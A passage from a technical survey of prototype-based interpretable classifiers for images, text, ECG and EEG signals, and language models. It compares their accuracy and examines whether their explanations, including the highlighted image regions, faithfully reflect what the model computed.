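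A prototype that covers a single grid square fits a long tail poorly. *Deformable ProtoPNet* divides each prototype into several parts, arranged 2 by 2 or 3 by 3. The network uses each image to compute how far to shift the parts, so the same prototype can match birds in different poses.

The shifting made almost no difference to accuracy. On full CUB photographs, *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) reports 86.1% with six 3 by 3 prototypes per species, compared with 85.9% for the same model with shifting turned off. With ten 2 by 2 prototypes per species, both versions reached 86.4%. The number of prototypes mattered more. Accuracy was 81.5% with one 3 by 3 prototype per species and 83.7% with three. The paper also acknowledges that all prototypes share the same shifts at a given position, and that the model sometimes gives high similarity scores to parts that look different to people.

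The backbone of ProtoViT is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to the others. Each prototype consists of smaller sub-prototypes that can match separate patches, and the model drops unnecessary ones. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), ProtoViT was more accurate than the opaque transformers it used as backbones. It was also more accurate than older prototype models with convolutional backbones, though some of that improvement comes from the transformer.

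### Prototypes with clearer meanings

Fewer or more flexible prototypes are still hard to use if nobody can tell what they represent. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) attribute this problem to the way earlier models learn from class labels. In their clip art example, one class consists of all pictures that contain a sun or a dog. A model that pulls pictures of the same class towards the same prototypes might learn a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs, which works well for classification but has no clear meaning.

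PIP-Net therefore learns which patches look alike before it sees any labels. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example with different colours, and trains the network to assign matching patches to the same prototype. This is a form of contrastive learning. Each patch has a list of probabilities, z, with one entry per prototype, and the penalty for a pair of matching patches is

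−ln(z′ · z″).

If there are two prototypes and the patches have probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the product is 0.74 and the penalty is 0.30. If both patches have probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the penalty is higher, at 0.69, even though the probabilities are identical. The penalty is zero only when both patches belong entirely to the same prototype. The network could bring the penalty to zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to a single prototype, so another penalty requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of training photographs.

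The network then trains on the labels too. The weights in the scoring layer can't be negative, and the training formula pushes small weights towards zero, so more than 99% of the weights end up at zero. On CUB, the version with a ConvNeXt backbone had 495 prototypes and an accuracy of 84.3%. A photograph contained ten relevant prototypes on average, four of them for the predicted species.

PIP-Net has no prototype vectors, so it has no projection step. Each prototype is one of the backbone's output channels, and the program illustrates it with the training patches that activate that channel most. Chen and colleagues contrasted this kind of search with ProtoPNet. The explanation is still built in because the channel is part of the calculation, but unlike in ProtoPNet, the displayed patches are not.

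The scoring layer also allows PIP-Net to abstain. An image that contains no relevant prototypes scores close to zero for every class, and the user can treat this as "none of the above". Nauta and colleagues trained a network on 37 breeds of cats and dogs and set thresholds so that it accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs. It then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. ProtoPNet's probabilities always add up to one, so it favours some species even when the image shows none of them.

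To measure how clear the prototypes were, Nauta and colleagues took the ten photographs that matched each one best and checked how often the matching patch contained the same bird part. On test photographs, this "purity" was 0.93 for PIP-Net, 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. However, the older models had ResNet backbones, and PIP-Net with a ResNet scored 0.65. So of PIP-Net's 0.47 lead over ProtoPNet, 0.28 comes from the change of backbone and 0.19 from the change of method.

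A prototype that always marks the wing can still leave the reader unsure whether the network is matching the wing's colour or its shape. ProtoConcepts, a 2023 model, shows several training patches for each prototype. If these are a blue wing, a blue head and a blue tail, the reader can guess that colour is what matters. Elhadri and colleagues point out that this still leaves the interpretation to the reader. LucidPPN separates colour inside the network. One branch processes a greyscale image, where shape and texture remain combined, and another processes only colour, so the explanation can show how much each branch contributed. Colour turned out to be unimportant on the car photographs, which makes sense because the same model of car comes in many colours.

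### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Some of the newest models go back to computing prototypes directly from the data. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that prototypes often repeat one another. Its method clusters the latent vectors of image patches and uses each cluster's average as a prototype, instead of adjusting prototypes by gradient descent.

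*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, which combines clustering with flexible regions. For each position in the latent grid, PCMNet computes the probability that it belongs to each of a few parts, such as a car's lights or grille, or to none of them. It uses these probabilities to compute one vector for each part of the image. It then clusters each part's vectors within each class, and the cluster centres serve as prototypes. A scoring layer with mostly zero weights adds up the similarities between the image's parts and the prototypes.

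Alehdaghi and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the prototypes that contributed most to a prediction and recording how much the model's performance dropped. The table shows their scores on CUB. A higher score means a larger drop.

| Model | One prototype deleted | Five deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PCMNet | 55.1 | 89.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 9.4 | 75.5 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 5.1 | 92.8 |

PCMNet has a large lead when one prototype is deleted, but PIP-Net is slightly ahead when five are. A large drop shows that the prototype mattered, but a small one doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful, because the explanation may correctly show that the model relied on many prototypes about equally. In the paper's own results, PCMNet's score for one deletion was 71.4 with four parts and 52.5 with nine, which fits this reading.

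PCMNet's prototypes also don't account for its whole score, because the scoring layer adds a term for features outside the parts, and no prototype represents that term. The CUB model has 2,954 cluster centres, more than ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes. The wider regions do seem to help when part of the image is hidden. When the researchers covered 10% to 30% of the image, centred on the strongest match, PCMNet's accuracy fell more gradually than ProtoPNet's or PIP-Net's. The AAAI version of the paper (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that PCMNet is also more robust under adversarial conditions.

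Other recent work extends PIP-Net's idea of learning from images before using labels. *ProtoSSL* (2026) applies this kind of pretraining to models that keep projection, and *DisParQ* (2026) uses it to find part concepts in vision foundation models (large image networks meant for many tasks). *ProtoQuant* (2026) is designed for general images as well as closely related classes such as bird species.

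### Three models under the same conditions

The comparisons so far come from the models' designers, who used different backbones and training data. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net themselves, with the same ResNet50 backbone and 7 by 7 grid. They used 22 measures of explanation quality, 13 of them new to the field.

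They organised the measures by the Co-12 properties, a checklist that Nauta and Seifert applied to part-prototype models in 2023. Six of the twelve concern the content of an explanation:

- Correctness: is it faithful to the model?
- Completeness: does it cover everything the output depended on?
- Consistency: do identical inputs get identical explanations?
- Continuity: do similar inputs get similar explanations?
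- Contrastivity: does it distinguish this outcome from others?
- Covariate complexity: are the features in it understandable?

Compactness, composition and confidence concern an explanation's size, its format and whether it includes a measure of certainty. Context, coherence and controllability concern whether the explanation suits users' needs, fits what they already know and lets them make changes. Schlinge and colleagues tested completeness, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity and compactness, but none of the three properties that concern the user.

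The table shows their main results for accuracy and size. NICO has ten kinds of animals, with different backgrounds in the training and test photographs. In AwA2, the task is to identify which of 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, an animal has. A prototype counts as active if its similarity score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the image.

| Data set | Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
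|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| | Prototypes | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| | Active per image | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Cars | Accuracy | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| | Prototypes | 1,960 | 201 | 514 |
| | Active per image | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| NICO | Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| | Active per image | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| AwA2 | Accuracy | 43.9% | 46.3% | 62.4% |
| | Prototypes | 490 | 168 | 206 |
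| | Active per image | 184 | 88 | 70 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four data sets, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that it is also the most interpretable of the three. ProtoPool always had the fewest prototypes in total, while PIP-Net usually had the fewest active ones. On NICO, however, PIP-Net had 71 active prototypes and ProtoPool had 3.

The count of active prototypes also makes ProtoPNet look more complicated than it is. If the best match scores 6.5, as the woodpecker's head did, any prototype that scores above 0.65 counts as active. Under ProtoPNet's formula, that includes every prototype within a squared distance of about 1.09, over 700 times that of the best match. Most of these prototypes have no effect on the predicted species. In both ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, about 99.3% of the weights in the scoring layer were practically zero on CUB, which leaves around 14 prototypes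 per species in each model. By this measure the two are equally compact, although ProtoPNet has 20 times as many active prototypes.

The measures of background use also give conflicting results. ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background most, even though its similarity score was meant to prevent this, and ProtoPNet's overlapped it least. One likely reason is that many species appear against the same sky or leaves, so backgrounds are easy to share across species. But when Schlinge and colleagues compared the average activation inside and outside the bird's outline, the three models had nearly identical results.

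Removing background prototypes from ProtoPNet didn't work well either. Chen and colleagues' procedure removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, but the remaining ones covered about as much background as before, and accuracy on CUB fell from 70.2% to 69.1%.

To test continuity, Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of images, and added noise, blur and compression. PIP-Net's matches changed least in position and strength, as expected for a model trained on altered copies of images. Its prototypes still changed rank, probably because the top scores were so close together. An explanation that lists only the best few matches could therefore change even when the prediction doesn't.

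All three models did poorly at representing one bird part per prototype, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. The PIP-Net paper reported a purity of 0.93, but it used a different backbone and counted only the ten best matches for each prototype, whereas Schlinge and colleagues used matches from the whole test set. A prototype can mark a wing in its ten best matches and other parts in weaker matches that still affect predictions.

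The shared conditions allow a fairer comparison of how the designs behave when nobody adapts the set-up to them, but they don't show which design is best with settings chosen for it. Accuracy on the birds and cars was about 5 to 10 points below the original reports. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this mostly to shorter latent vectors in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and to a coarser grid in PIP-Net than the original 28 by 28 positions. The order also changed on CUB, where ProtoPool was 3 points behind ProtoPNet instead of slightly ahead.

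### Accuracy gaps and costs

How much accuracy a prototype model loses depends on what we compare it with. On birds and cars, recent models are often at least as accurate as an opaque network with the same backbone. PCMNet reached 84.7% on CUB (birds) and 88.7% on cars, compared with 81.2% and 84.1% for a plain ResNet50. (Another table in the same paper gives the ResNet50 83.2% on CUB, which would reduce PCMNet's lead there from 3.5 points to 1.5.) ProtoViT was also more accurate than its own backbones.

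The gap is larger on more varied images. On PartImageNet, which has 158 classes of everyday objects and animals, PIP-Net reached 85% in 2023, while an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%. Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for this data set, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Comparisons with the best opaque models are also less favourable. In 2020, a single ProtoTree was 5.3 percentage points less accurate on CUB than the best opaque model in its comparison, which reached 87.5%. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2%, but a reader then has to follow up to 45 tests instead of nine. Opaque models that used larger images had already reached 90.4%.

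Comparing an image with prototypes takes little computation. With 2,000 prototypes, 49 grid positions and vectors of 128 numbers, ProtoPNet needs about 12.5 million multiplications for this step, whereas the backbone needs billions. Finer grids require more computation. Alehdaghi and colleagues count 18.4 billion operations per image for ProtoPNet, 17.5 billion for PCMNet, and 27.6 or 32.3 billion for PIP-Net, depending on the backbone. All of these models have between 25 and 30 million adjustable parameters.

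Training takes more work because it has more stages and settings. ProtoPShare first needs a fully trained ProtoPNet and then a round of adjustment after every merge. PIP-Net needs ten passes through the data without labels and 60 more with them. In ProtoTree, each extra level doubles the number of prototypes to train. Schlinge and colleagues ran 50 trials on each data set to find suitable settings, and still fell short of the published accuracies.

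### Why opaque models remain more common

Elhadri and colleagues give these drawbacks as part of the reason prototype models have not displaced opaque ones. For the 2026 version of their survey, they started with 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 published in leading journals and conferences between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 are about images. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and then fell, which may partly reflect the selection method.

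The main problem they identify is with the prototypes themselves. A small set is easier to read, but a larger one lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes, and nobody knows how to find the right number. Prototypes can also represent the background, mix several ideas or match parts that look different to people. These flaws weaken the case for accepting lower accuracy in return for an explanation. Two training runs on the same data can produce different prototypes, so the explanation a user sees depends partly on chance.

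Prototype models are also often poorly suited to practical tasks. Most classify closely related objects and assign one label to each image. They usually work with images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels and a digital microscope slide can have billions. Like ProtoPNet, many ignore how parts are arranged and can't count, so they can't distinguish one tumour from five.

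Potential users also can't easily tell which model is best, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure an explanation's quality. Tests with experts on real tasks would be the most convincing, but they are expensive and rare. Of the 53 papers, 45 present methods and only three are analyses. By the survey's classification, none of the 53 tackles the problems of safety and practical use, although a few let people correct a model's prototypes.

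This account is plausible, but it is based on limitations that researchers describe in their own papers. Elhadri and colleagues did not ask hospitals or companies why they chose an opaque model, so their survey can't show which obstacle matters most. If it is accuracy, a model like ProtoViT may already be good enough for some tasks, but higher accuracy will not help much if the main obstacle is that the prototypes' meaning is unclear.

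## How do prototypes work for text and other sequences?

Sentences, heartbeats and car fault histories have no grid of patches to compare, and their meaning depends on order. "The food was good but the service was slow" and "the service was slow but the food was good" contain the same words but leave different impressions. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Qu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, which therefore compares whole sequences. Later text models compare sentences or phrases instead.

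### From a sequence to a prediction

ProSeNet's backbone is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers after each item. The final list is the latent vector for the whole sequence. The experiments use long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks designed to retain information over many steps.

The prototypes are latent vectors of the same length. If d is the distance between a sequence and a prototype, then

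similarity = exp(−d²).

This similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Squared distances of 0.01 and 0.001 give similarities of 0.990 and 0.999, whereas ProtoPNet's formula gives 4.62 and 6.91. Because the similarity can't exceed 1, one near-perfect match can't dominate the result unless its prototype also has a large weight.

The scoring layer is like ProtoPNet's, but its weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only add to a class's score. In the paper's example, the network classifies the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative, and the explanation lists two prototypes.

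| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

The two contributions add up to 1.78. If no other prototype added anything to either class, the probability of "negative" would be about 86%.

A list of similarities can mislead without the weights. For a positive review in the same paper, the three prototypes shown have similarities of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.50 and weights of 1.58, 1.23 and 2.82. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of 1.36, 0.84 and 1.41, so the least similar prototype contributes the most.

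### Training and trimming the prototypes

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus four weighted penalties. Two of them, for clustering and evidence, are Li and colleagues' R₂ and R₁ with sums in place of averages, and they keep sequences and prototypes close to each other. The third discourages near-duplicates:

diversity = Σ over pairs of prototypes of max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)².

If d_min is 1, the diversity penalty is 0.36 for two prototypes 0.4 apart, 0.01 for two that are 0.9 apart, and zero for two that are more than 1 apart. Ming and colleagues found that without this penalty, accuracy on protein sequences was lower at every number of prototypes they tried. The fourth penalty, for sparsity, is the sum of the absolute weights in the scoring layer.

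Every four passes through the data, ProSeNet projects its prototypes onto whole training sequences. Unlike ProtoPNet, it doesn't assign prototypes to classes beforehand, so it can project each prototype onto a training sequence from any class.

The closest sequence may include irrelevant items, so ProSeNet can also look for a shorter version whose latent vector is close to the prototype. Trying every version is impractical because each item can be kept or deleted, which gives a 24-word review almost 17 million versions. ProSeNet instead uses beam search, which follows only a few candidates at a time. It starts with the three training sequences closest to the prototype and generates every version of each with one item deleted. It keeps the three best results and repeats the process on them. The latent vector of the best version found becomes the prototype.

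Trimming shortened the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words on restaurant reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids on proteins, with no significant change in accuracy. But a trimmed prototype may be a string of words that nobody wrote, such as "pizza is good but won't slow not". The display shows the remaining words in capitals within the full review, which makes them easier to understand.

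### Accuracy on four kinds of data

The table compares ProSeNet with ordinary LSTMs. For proteins and heartbeats, both networks read the sequence in both directions.

| Data | Task | ProSeNet | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle fault logs | Predict future faults, out of 92 types | 0.759 | 0.751 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Positive or negative | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| | One to five stars | 60.7% | 60.7% |
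| Proteins | Identify the family, out of 100 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Heartbeats | Identify the type, out of five | 97.7% | 98.0% |

The figures for vehicles are mean average precision, which is higher when the correct faults are near the top of the model's five best guesses. On another measure, the share of actual faults among those five guesses, ProSeNet scored slightly lower, at 0.473 against 0.479.

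Using prototypes lowered accuracy very little here, but most of these sequences are short. The fault logs average 2.31 events, and Ming and colleagues kept only reviews of fewer than 25 words, partly so that people in a later study could compare them easily. On heartbeats, ProSeNet and the LSTM also differ more in the kinds of errors they make than in overall accuracy. Averaged over the five types, 85.0% of ProSeNet's labels for a type were correct, compared with 90.0% for the LSTM, but ProSeNet found 92.6% of the beats of a type, compared with 89.3% for the LSTM.

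Accuracy rose steeply with the first few prototypes and levelled off after about 40 for the reviews and 100 for the proteins. Ming and colleagues suggest starting with one prototype per class and adding more until the improvement becomes too small to matter. This is a sensible way to limit the number, but it doesn't test whether people can understand the prototypes.

### Which words matched?

The similarity of 0.69 in the pizza example is between two whole reviews, and the calculation doesn't divide it among their words. Both reviews praise the food, complain about the service and contain the word "but", and a reader has to guess how much each of these mattered. Trimming shows which words of the prototype are enough to produce roughly the same vector, but not which words of the new review made it similar.

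Looking at several matches can correct a wrong guess about what a prototype represents. In one prototype, the reviewer praises the pizza and then complains about slow delivery. In one of its closest matches among other reviews, with a similarity of 0.76, the reviewer praises the service and complains that the food was bland. The prototype therefore seems to represent praise followed by a complaint, whatever the complaint is about, though a reader who saw only the prototype might think it represents slow service.

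As texts get longer, it gets harder to guess why a text resembles its prototype. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a ten-sentence review that mentions a long wait, good food and a rude waiter before deciding that the meal wasn't worth the money. If its prototype is a review that also covers several topics, it is hard to tell why the two are similar.

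### One prototype per sentence

ProtoryNet, a model by Hong and colleagues, matches each sentence in a text to its closest prototype. A pretrained encoder turns the sentence into 512 numbers. The model then computes the sentence's similarity to each prototype and sets all but the highest to zero. If a sentence has similarities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 to three prototypes, the model passes on 0, 0.9 and 0. An LSTM processes these lists in sentence order and predicts the class of the whole text.

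The explanation shows the matched prototypes in order, each with a sentiment score between 0 and 1. The program gets this score by running the prototype through the trained model as if it were a complete review. In one negative review, the first sentence matches "I love this place", which scores 0.972, and the next three match complaints that score 0.027 or less, so a reader can see that the tone changes after the first sentence.

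ProtoryNet also needs few prototypes. Hong and colleagues started with 200, removed those that were rarely the closest match, and retrained the later layers. On each of six sets of reviews, between 7 and 23 prototypes were enough to keep the original accuracy, and the 15 for Yelp fit on half a page.

With so few prototypes, some matches are poor. "I used to LOVE this place" matched "I love this place", though it means nearly the opposite. In a positive review, "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" matched a prototype that scores 0.028 and is about taking one's money somewhere with better service.

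The LSTM makes its prediction from the similarities, not from the line of sentiment scores, and how it combines them is opaque. Hong and colleagues tried replacing it with simpler rules based on the sentiment scores. On Yelp, averaging the scores gave 80.2% accuracy and a decision tree gave 92.3%, compared with 96.2% for the LSTM. So the explanation shows how the model represents each sentence but not how the LSTM combines the similarities, which matters a lot for accuracy.

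The best version of ProtoryNet was more accurate than ProSeNet on all six data sets and averaged only 1.9 points below DistilBERT, a compact opaque transformer. Much of the lead over ProSeNet comes from continuing to train the large encoder. When Hong and colleagues froze the encoder, ProtoryNet led by 0.8 to 4.2 points on five data sets and trailed by 9.8 on the sixth, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. About two-thirds of those reviews have fewer than 25 words, which leaves little to gain from splitting them into sentences. But the frozen version also did worse on the longer Rotten Tomatoes reviews, so length can't fully explain the gap.

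### Prototypes on top of transformers

Other researchers kept whole-text prototypes but replaced the recurrent backbone with a pretrained transformer. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) did this to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. A sentence without propaganda is hard to explain by resemblance because it is identified by what it lacks. ProtoTEx therefore has 19 prototypes for propaganda and a single "negative prototype" for everything else, and it trains the two kinds in turn.

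ProtoTEx had an F1 score of 0.75, matching BART-large, the transformer it is built on. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, averaged here over the two classes.) A simpler version without the negative prototype or the alternating training scored 0.62. Rescaling the distances raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.75 and made the prototypes less repetitive. The five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes make a list of 100, of which only 17 were distinct without rescaling and 88 with it.

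ProtoTEx's predictions depend only on distances to prototypes, so Das and colleagues call its explanations faithful by design. That description fits the distances, but the reader sees training sentences near the prototypes, with no words marked. In one example, a sentence describing a scandal as a "feeding frenzy" retrieves another that calls an investigation a "witch hunt". The resemblance is clear once someone points out the two phrases, but otherwise a reader might think the model was matching political topics.

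*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) highlights words by adding an attention layer that gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a weight. The text's latent vector is the average of its token vectors, using these weights, which add up to one. The model calculates the weights once, before it compares the text with any prototype. If a review resembles one prototype for its praise and another for its complaint, the highlighting is the same for both. The transformer has also already mixed information from the rest of the text into each token's vector, so a highlighted word's vector may also carry the meaning of its neighbours.

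Proto-lm's accuracy was close to that of the underlying transformers. With RoBERTa-large, for instance, it scored 95.8% on film reviews, compared with 95.6% without prototypes. However, its accuracy generally kept rising until it had about 1,000 prototypes, far more than ProtoryNet's 7 to 23.

Xie and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the prototypes most similar to an input. The model's confidence fell further as they removed more of them, while removing the least similar prototypes had little effect. The test confirms that the listed prototypes affect the output, which we would expect from a model that adds up weighted similarities. It can't show whether the training text displayed for a prototype conveys what its vector represents. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are only as interpretable as the underlying language model.

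### What counts as a part of a text?

ProtoLens (Wei and Zhu, 2024, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*) comes closest to ProtoPNet's pairing of image patches. It slides a window along the text and compares each short run of words with each prototype. For every prototype, it then estimates the position and length of the best-matching span and selects it. The model encodes the selected text and compares it with the prototype. A logistic regression then weights and adds the similarities. The strongest matches for one positive film review are as follows.

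| Selected span | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "highly entertaining flick" | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| "some great actors playing these characters" | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |
| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |

This identifies the matching words much better than ProSeNet or Proto-lm does, because each prototype has its own span. The match can still be doubtful. In one negative review, the model selects "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matches it to sentences about forcing oneself to sit through a film, although out of context the same words could be praise.

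Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens is more accurate than earlier prototype models on five data sets. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 90.3%, against 87.1% for ProtoryNet and 86.3% for ProSeNet. But their ProtoryNet figures are identical to those Hong and colleagues reported for the version with a frozen encoder. The fully trained version scored higher than ProtoLens on IMDB, at 91.4%, and the same on Yelp. ProtoLens still leads on the other three data sets, by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

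So a part can be a sentence, a phrase or a weighted set of words, and there is no agreed reason to prefer one. Elhadri and colleagues consider the definition of a prototype outside images an open problem, and only two of the 53 papers they surveyed are about text. They suggest borrowing from linguistics, where one proposal defines a prototypical sentence as an affirmative statement in the active voice. But that definition describes a typical English sentence, not a typical review. It would exclude two of ProtoryNet's 15 Yelp prototypes, the negative "I won't be going back" and one that begins with the passive "The steak was cooked perfectly", though both seem very useful for classifying reviews.

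### Heartbeats and brain waves

Whole-sequence prototypes are easier to interpret for signals with a standard shape. ProSeNet's heartbeat model had 23 prototypes left after those with small weights were removed. Each is a single beat that a cardiologist can compare with a new one by eye. One shows a long flat line where a beat is missing. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (2019) used ten prototypes for heart signals related to bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat. A diversity penalty again improved accuracy, but the prototypes bunched together when it was too strong.

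*ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which detects epilepsy-related discharges in recordings of brain activity (EEGs), uses the entire recording because the signals from different parts of the head need to be read together. Eight experts voted on each recording, and the model has a class for each number of yes votes, from zero to eight, with 12 prototypes per class. A doctor can therefore see that a new recording resembles one on which the experts were evenly split, which a yes-or-no label would not show.

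*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) uses heart recordings as prototypes in post hoc explanations that show how a patient's recording would have to change to get a different diagnosis. The prototypes are medoids, which are actual recordings from the dataset, so they are physically plausible. The altered recording isn't guaranteed to be plausible, because it combines the patient's signal with changes at a few influential points.

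### Prototypes inside language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text, so its "classes" are tens of thousands of tokens. With 50,000 tokens and 1,024 prototypes, a scoring layer like ProtoPNet's would need 51 million weights. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid this with a design called PRISM. At each position, the backbone produces a latent vector z. PRISM measures its similarity to every prototype and keeps only the highest few, typically 16 in the small experiments. It then splits z into two parts:

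z = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r,

where aᵢ is the similarity to prototype pᵢ and r is the residual, meaning whatever the prototypes leave out. The output layer is a matrix W that turns z into a score for every token, so each token's score splits in the same way, into one contribution per prototype and one from the residual.

In one example, the model has to continue a children's story that says a broken thing can be fixed "with a little". One prototype favours "bit", another favours "help" and "work", and a third favours "love" and "care". The program also retrieves training passages close to each prototype. Another language model named the prototypes from this kind of evidence, so the names are interpretations.

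The two parts always add up to z because the residual is defined as whatever the prototype part leaves out. The finished model's scores are therefore the same as they would be without prototypes. Any set of vectors could split z this way, so the explanation is informative only if the residual is small and the prototypes are meaningful.

Ley and colleagues tested both conditions on a model trained on simple stories, which had a cross-entropy of 1.25. Removing the residual raised the cross-entropy by 0.64, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08, so the predictions depend mostly on the prototypes. These figures were almost the same without the clustering penalties, which pull prototypes and real latent vectors together. But the penalties raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real latent vector from 0.18 to 0.99, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding prototypes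 to an already trained model worked less well, with an average similarity of 0.47 at best.

PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues argue that a prototype should represent a range of likely continuations, whereas a single training position has only one observed next token. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026. On average, these models beat ordinary models of the same size on standard tests or came within 2.5 percentage points of them.

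*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "prototype" more loosely. Its prototypes are learned vectors that replace self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Each prototype collects information from earlier tokens that resemble it and passes that information to later tokens that also resemble it. Some prototypes come to respond to concepts people can name, such as "woman". But a prototype doesn't correspond to any training example, so the model can't justify a prediction by showing a similar one.

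This design also loses more accuracy. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a standard transformer trained on the same data. When Yordanov and colleagues lengthened the text that smaller models could use from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the standard transformer improved steadily, while the prototype version got slightly worse. They attribute this to a bottleneck, since all information about earlier tokens has to pass through 32 prototypes per layer.

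## Does the highlighted region show what the model used?

The main argument for built-in explanations is that they can't misrepresent the computation because they are part of it. Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". For instance, the scores and weights on the woodpecker's scoring sheet are the numbers the network multiplied and added up, whereas a post hoc heat map isn't guaranteed to reflect what the network computed.

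The argument is sound for the numbers, but the explanation also includes pictures. Chen and colleagues treat the training patch as a faithful picture of its prototype, which the argument does not guarantee.

| Link in the explanation | Is it exact? |
|---|---|
| Latent vector and prototype to similarity score | Yes, by a fixed formula |
| Similarity scores and weights to class total | Yes, if the display lists all of them |
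| Prototype to training photograph | Yes, after projection |
| Latent vector to a box of pixels, in either photograph | No, the program assumes that grid position matches image position |

The boxes play no part in the prediction. If we swapped the rows and columns of the 7 by 7 grid after the backbone produced it, the prediction would stay the same, because the network takes each prototype's highest score over all 49 positions. But the program would draw most of the boxes somewhere else. Carmichael and colleagues use a swap of this kind to argue that the model only assumes, and does not enforce, that positions in the grid match positions in the image.

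Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, show that ordinary network layers can break the assumption too. They built a two-layer network in which only the top-left pixel of a 3 by 3 image activates the bottom-right position of the output. Enlarging that output to the size of the image, as ProtoPNet does, highlights the wrong corner. They chose the weights by hand, so the example shows that the highlighting method can fail, but not that it often fails in trained networks.

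### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a latent vector is the set of pixels that can affect it. In a typical image network, each value depends on a 3 by 3 block of values in the layer below. Two such layers give a receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels, and three give 7 by 7. The receptive field grows faster as the network reduces the resolution of its grid. Once a 224-pixel image has become a 14 by 14 grid, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, and each further layer widens the receptive field by 32 pixels.

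Carmichael and colleagues found that most of the backbones in earlier part-prototype papers have an average receptive field of 100% of the image, so every latent vector can depend on every pixel. VGG19 had the lowest average, about 70%, but ProtoPNet draws its box around just the top 5% of the activation map. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that the original ProtoPNet code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

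However, a receptive field includes every pixel that could have any effect, and a pixel in a far corner may make almost no difference. To find out whether the boxes mislead people in practice, researchers have to change some pixels and see how the scores change.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

If a box contained everything that mattered to a match, changes outside it would have no effect. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this idea into a test. For each CUB test photograph, they find the prototype with the highest similarity score and draw a box around the top 10% of its activation map. (This is twice the share that ProtoPNet normally uses, which makes the test a little easier to pass.) They then run an adversarial attack that lowers the prototype's score by changing only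 pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps. The benchmark compares the original and altered photographs in four ways:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, divided by the total area they cover.
- Activation change is the fall in the prototype's highest score, as a share of the original score.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from wrong classes that outscore it.
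- Accuracy change is the model's accuracy on the original photographs minus its accuracy on the altered ones.

All four would be zero if nothing outside the box mattered.

Sacha and colleagues also tried two changes to training. One adds an alignment loss. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blanked out, and the loss penalises any difference between the two activation maps. The other change, masking, covers random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise. The table shows the results for the original models and for the best version of each trained with these changes.

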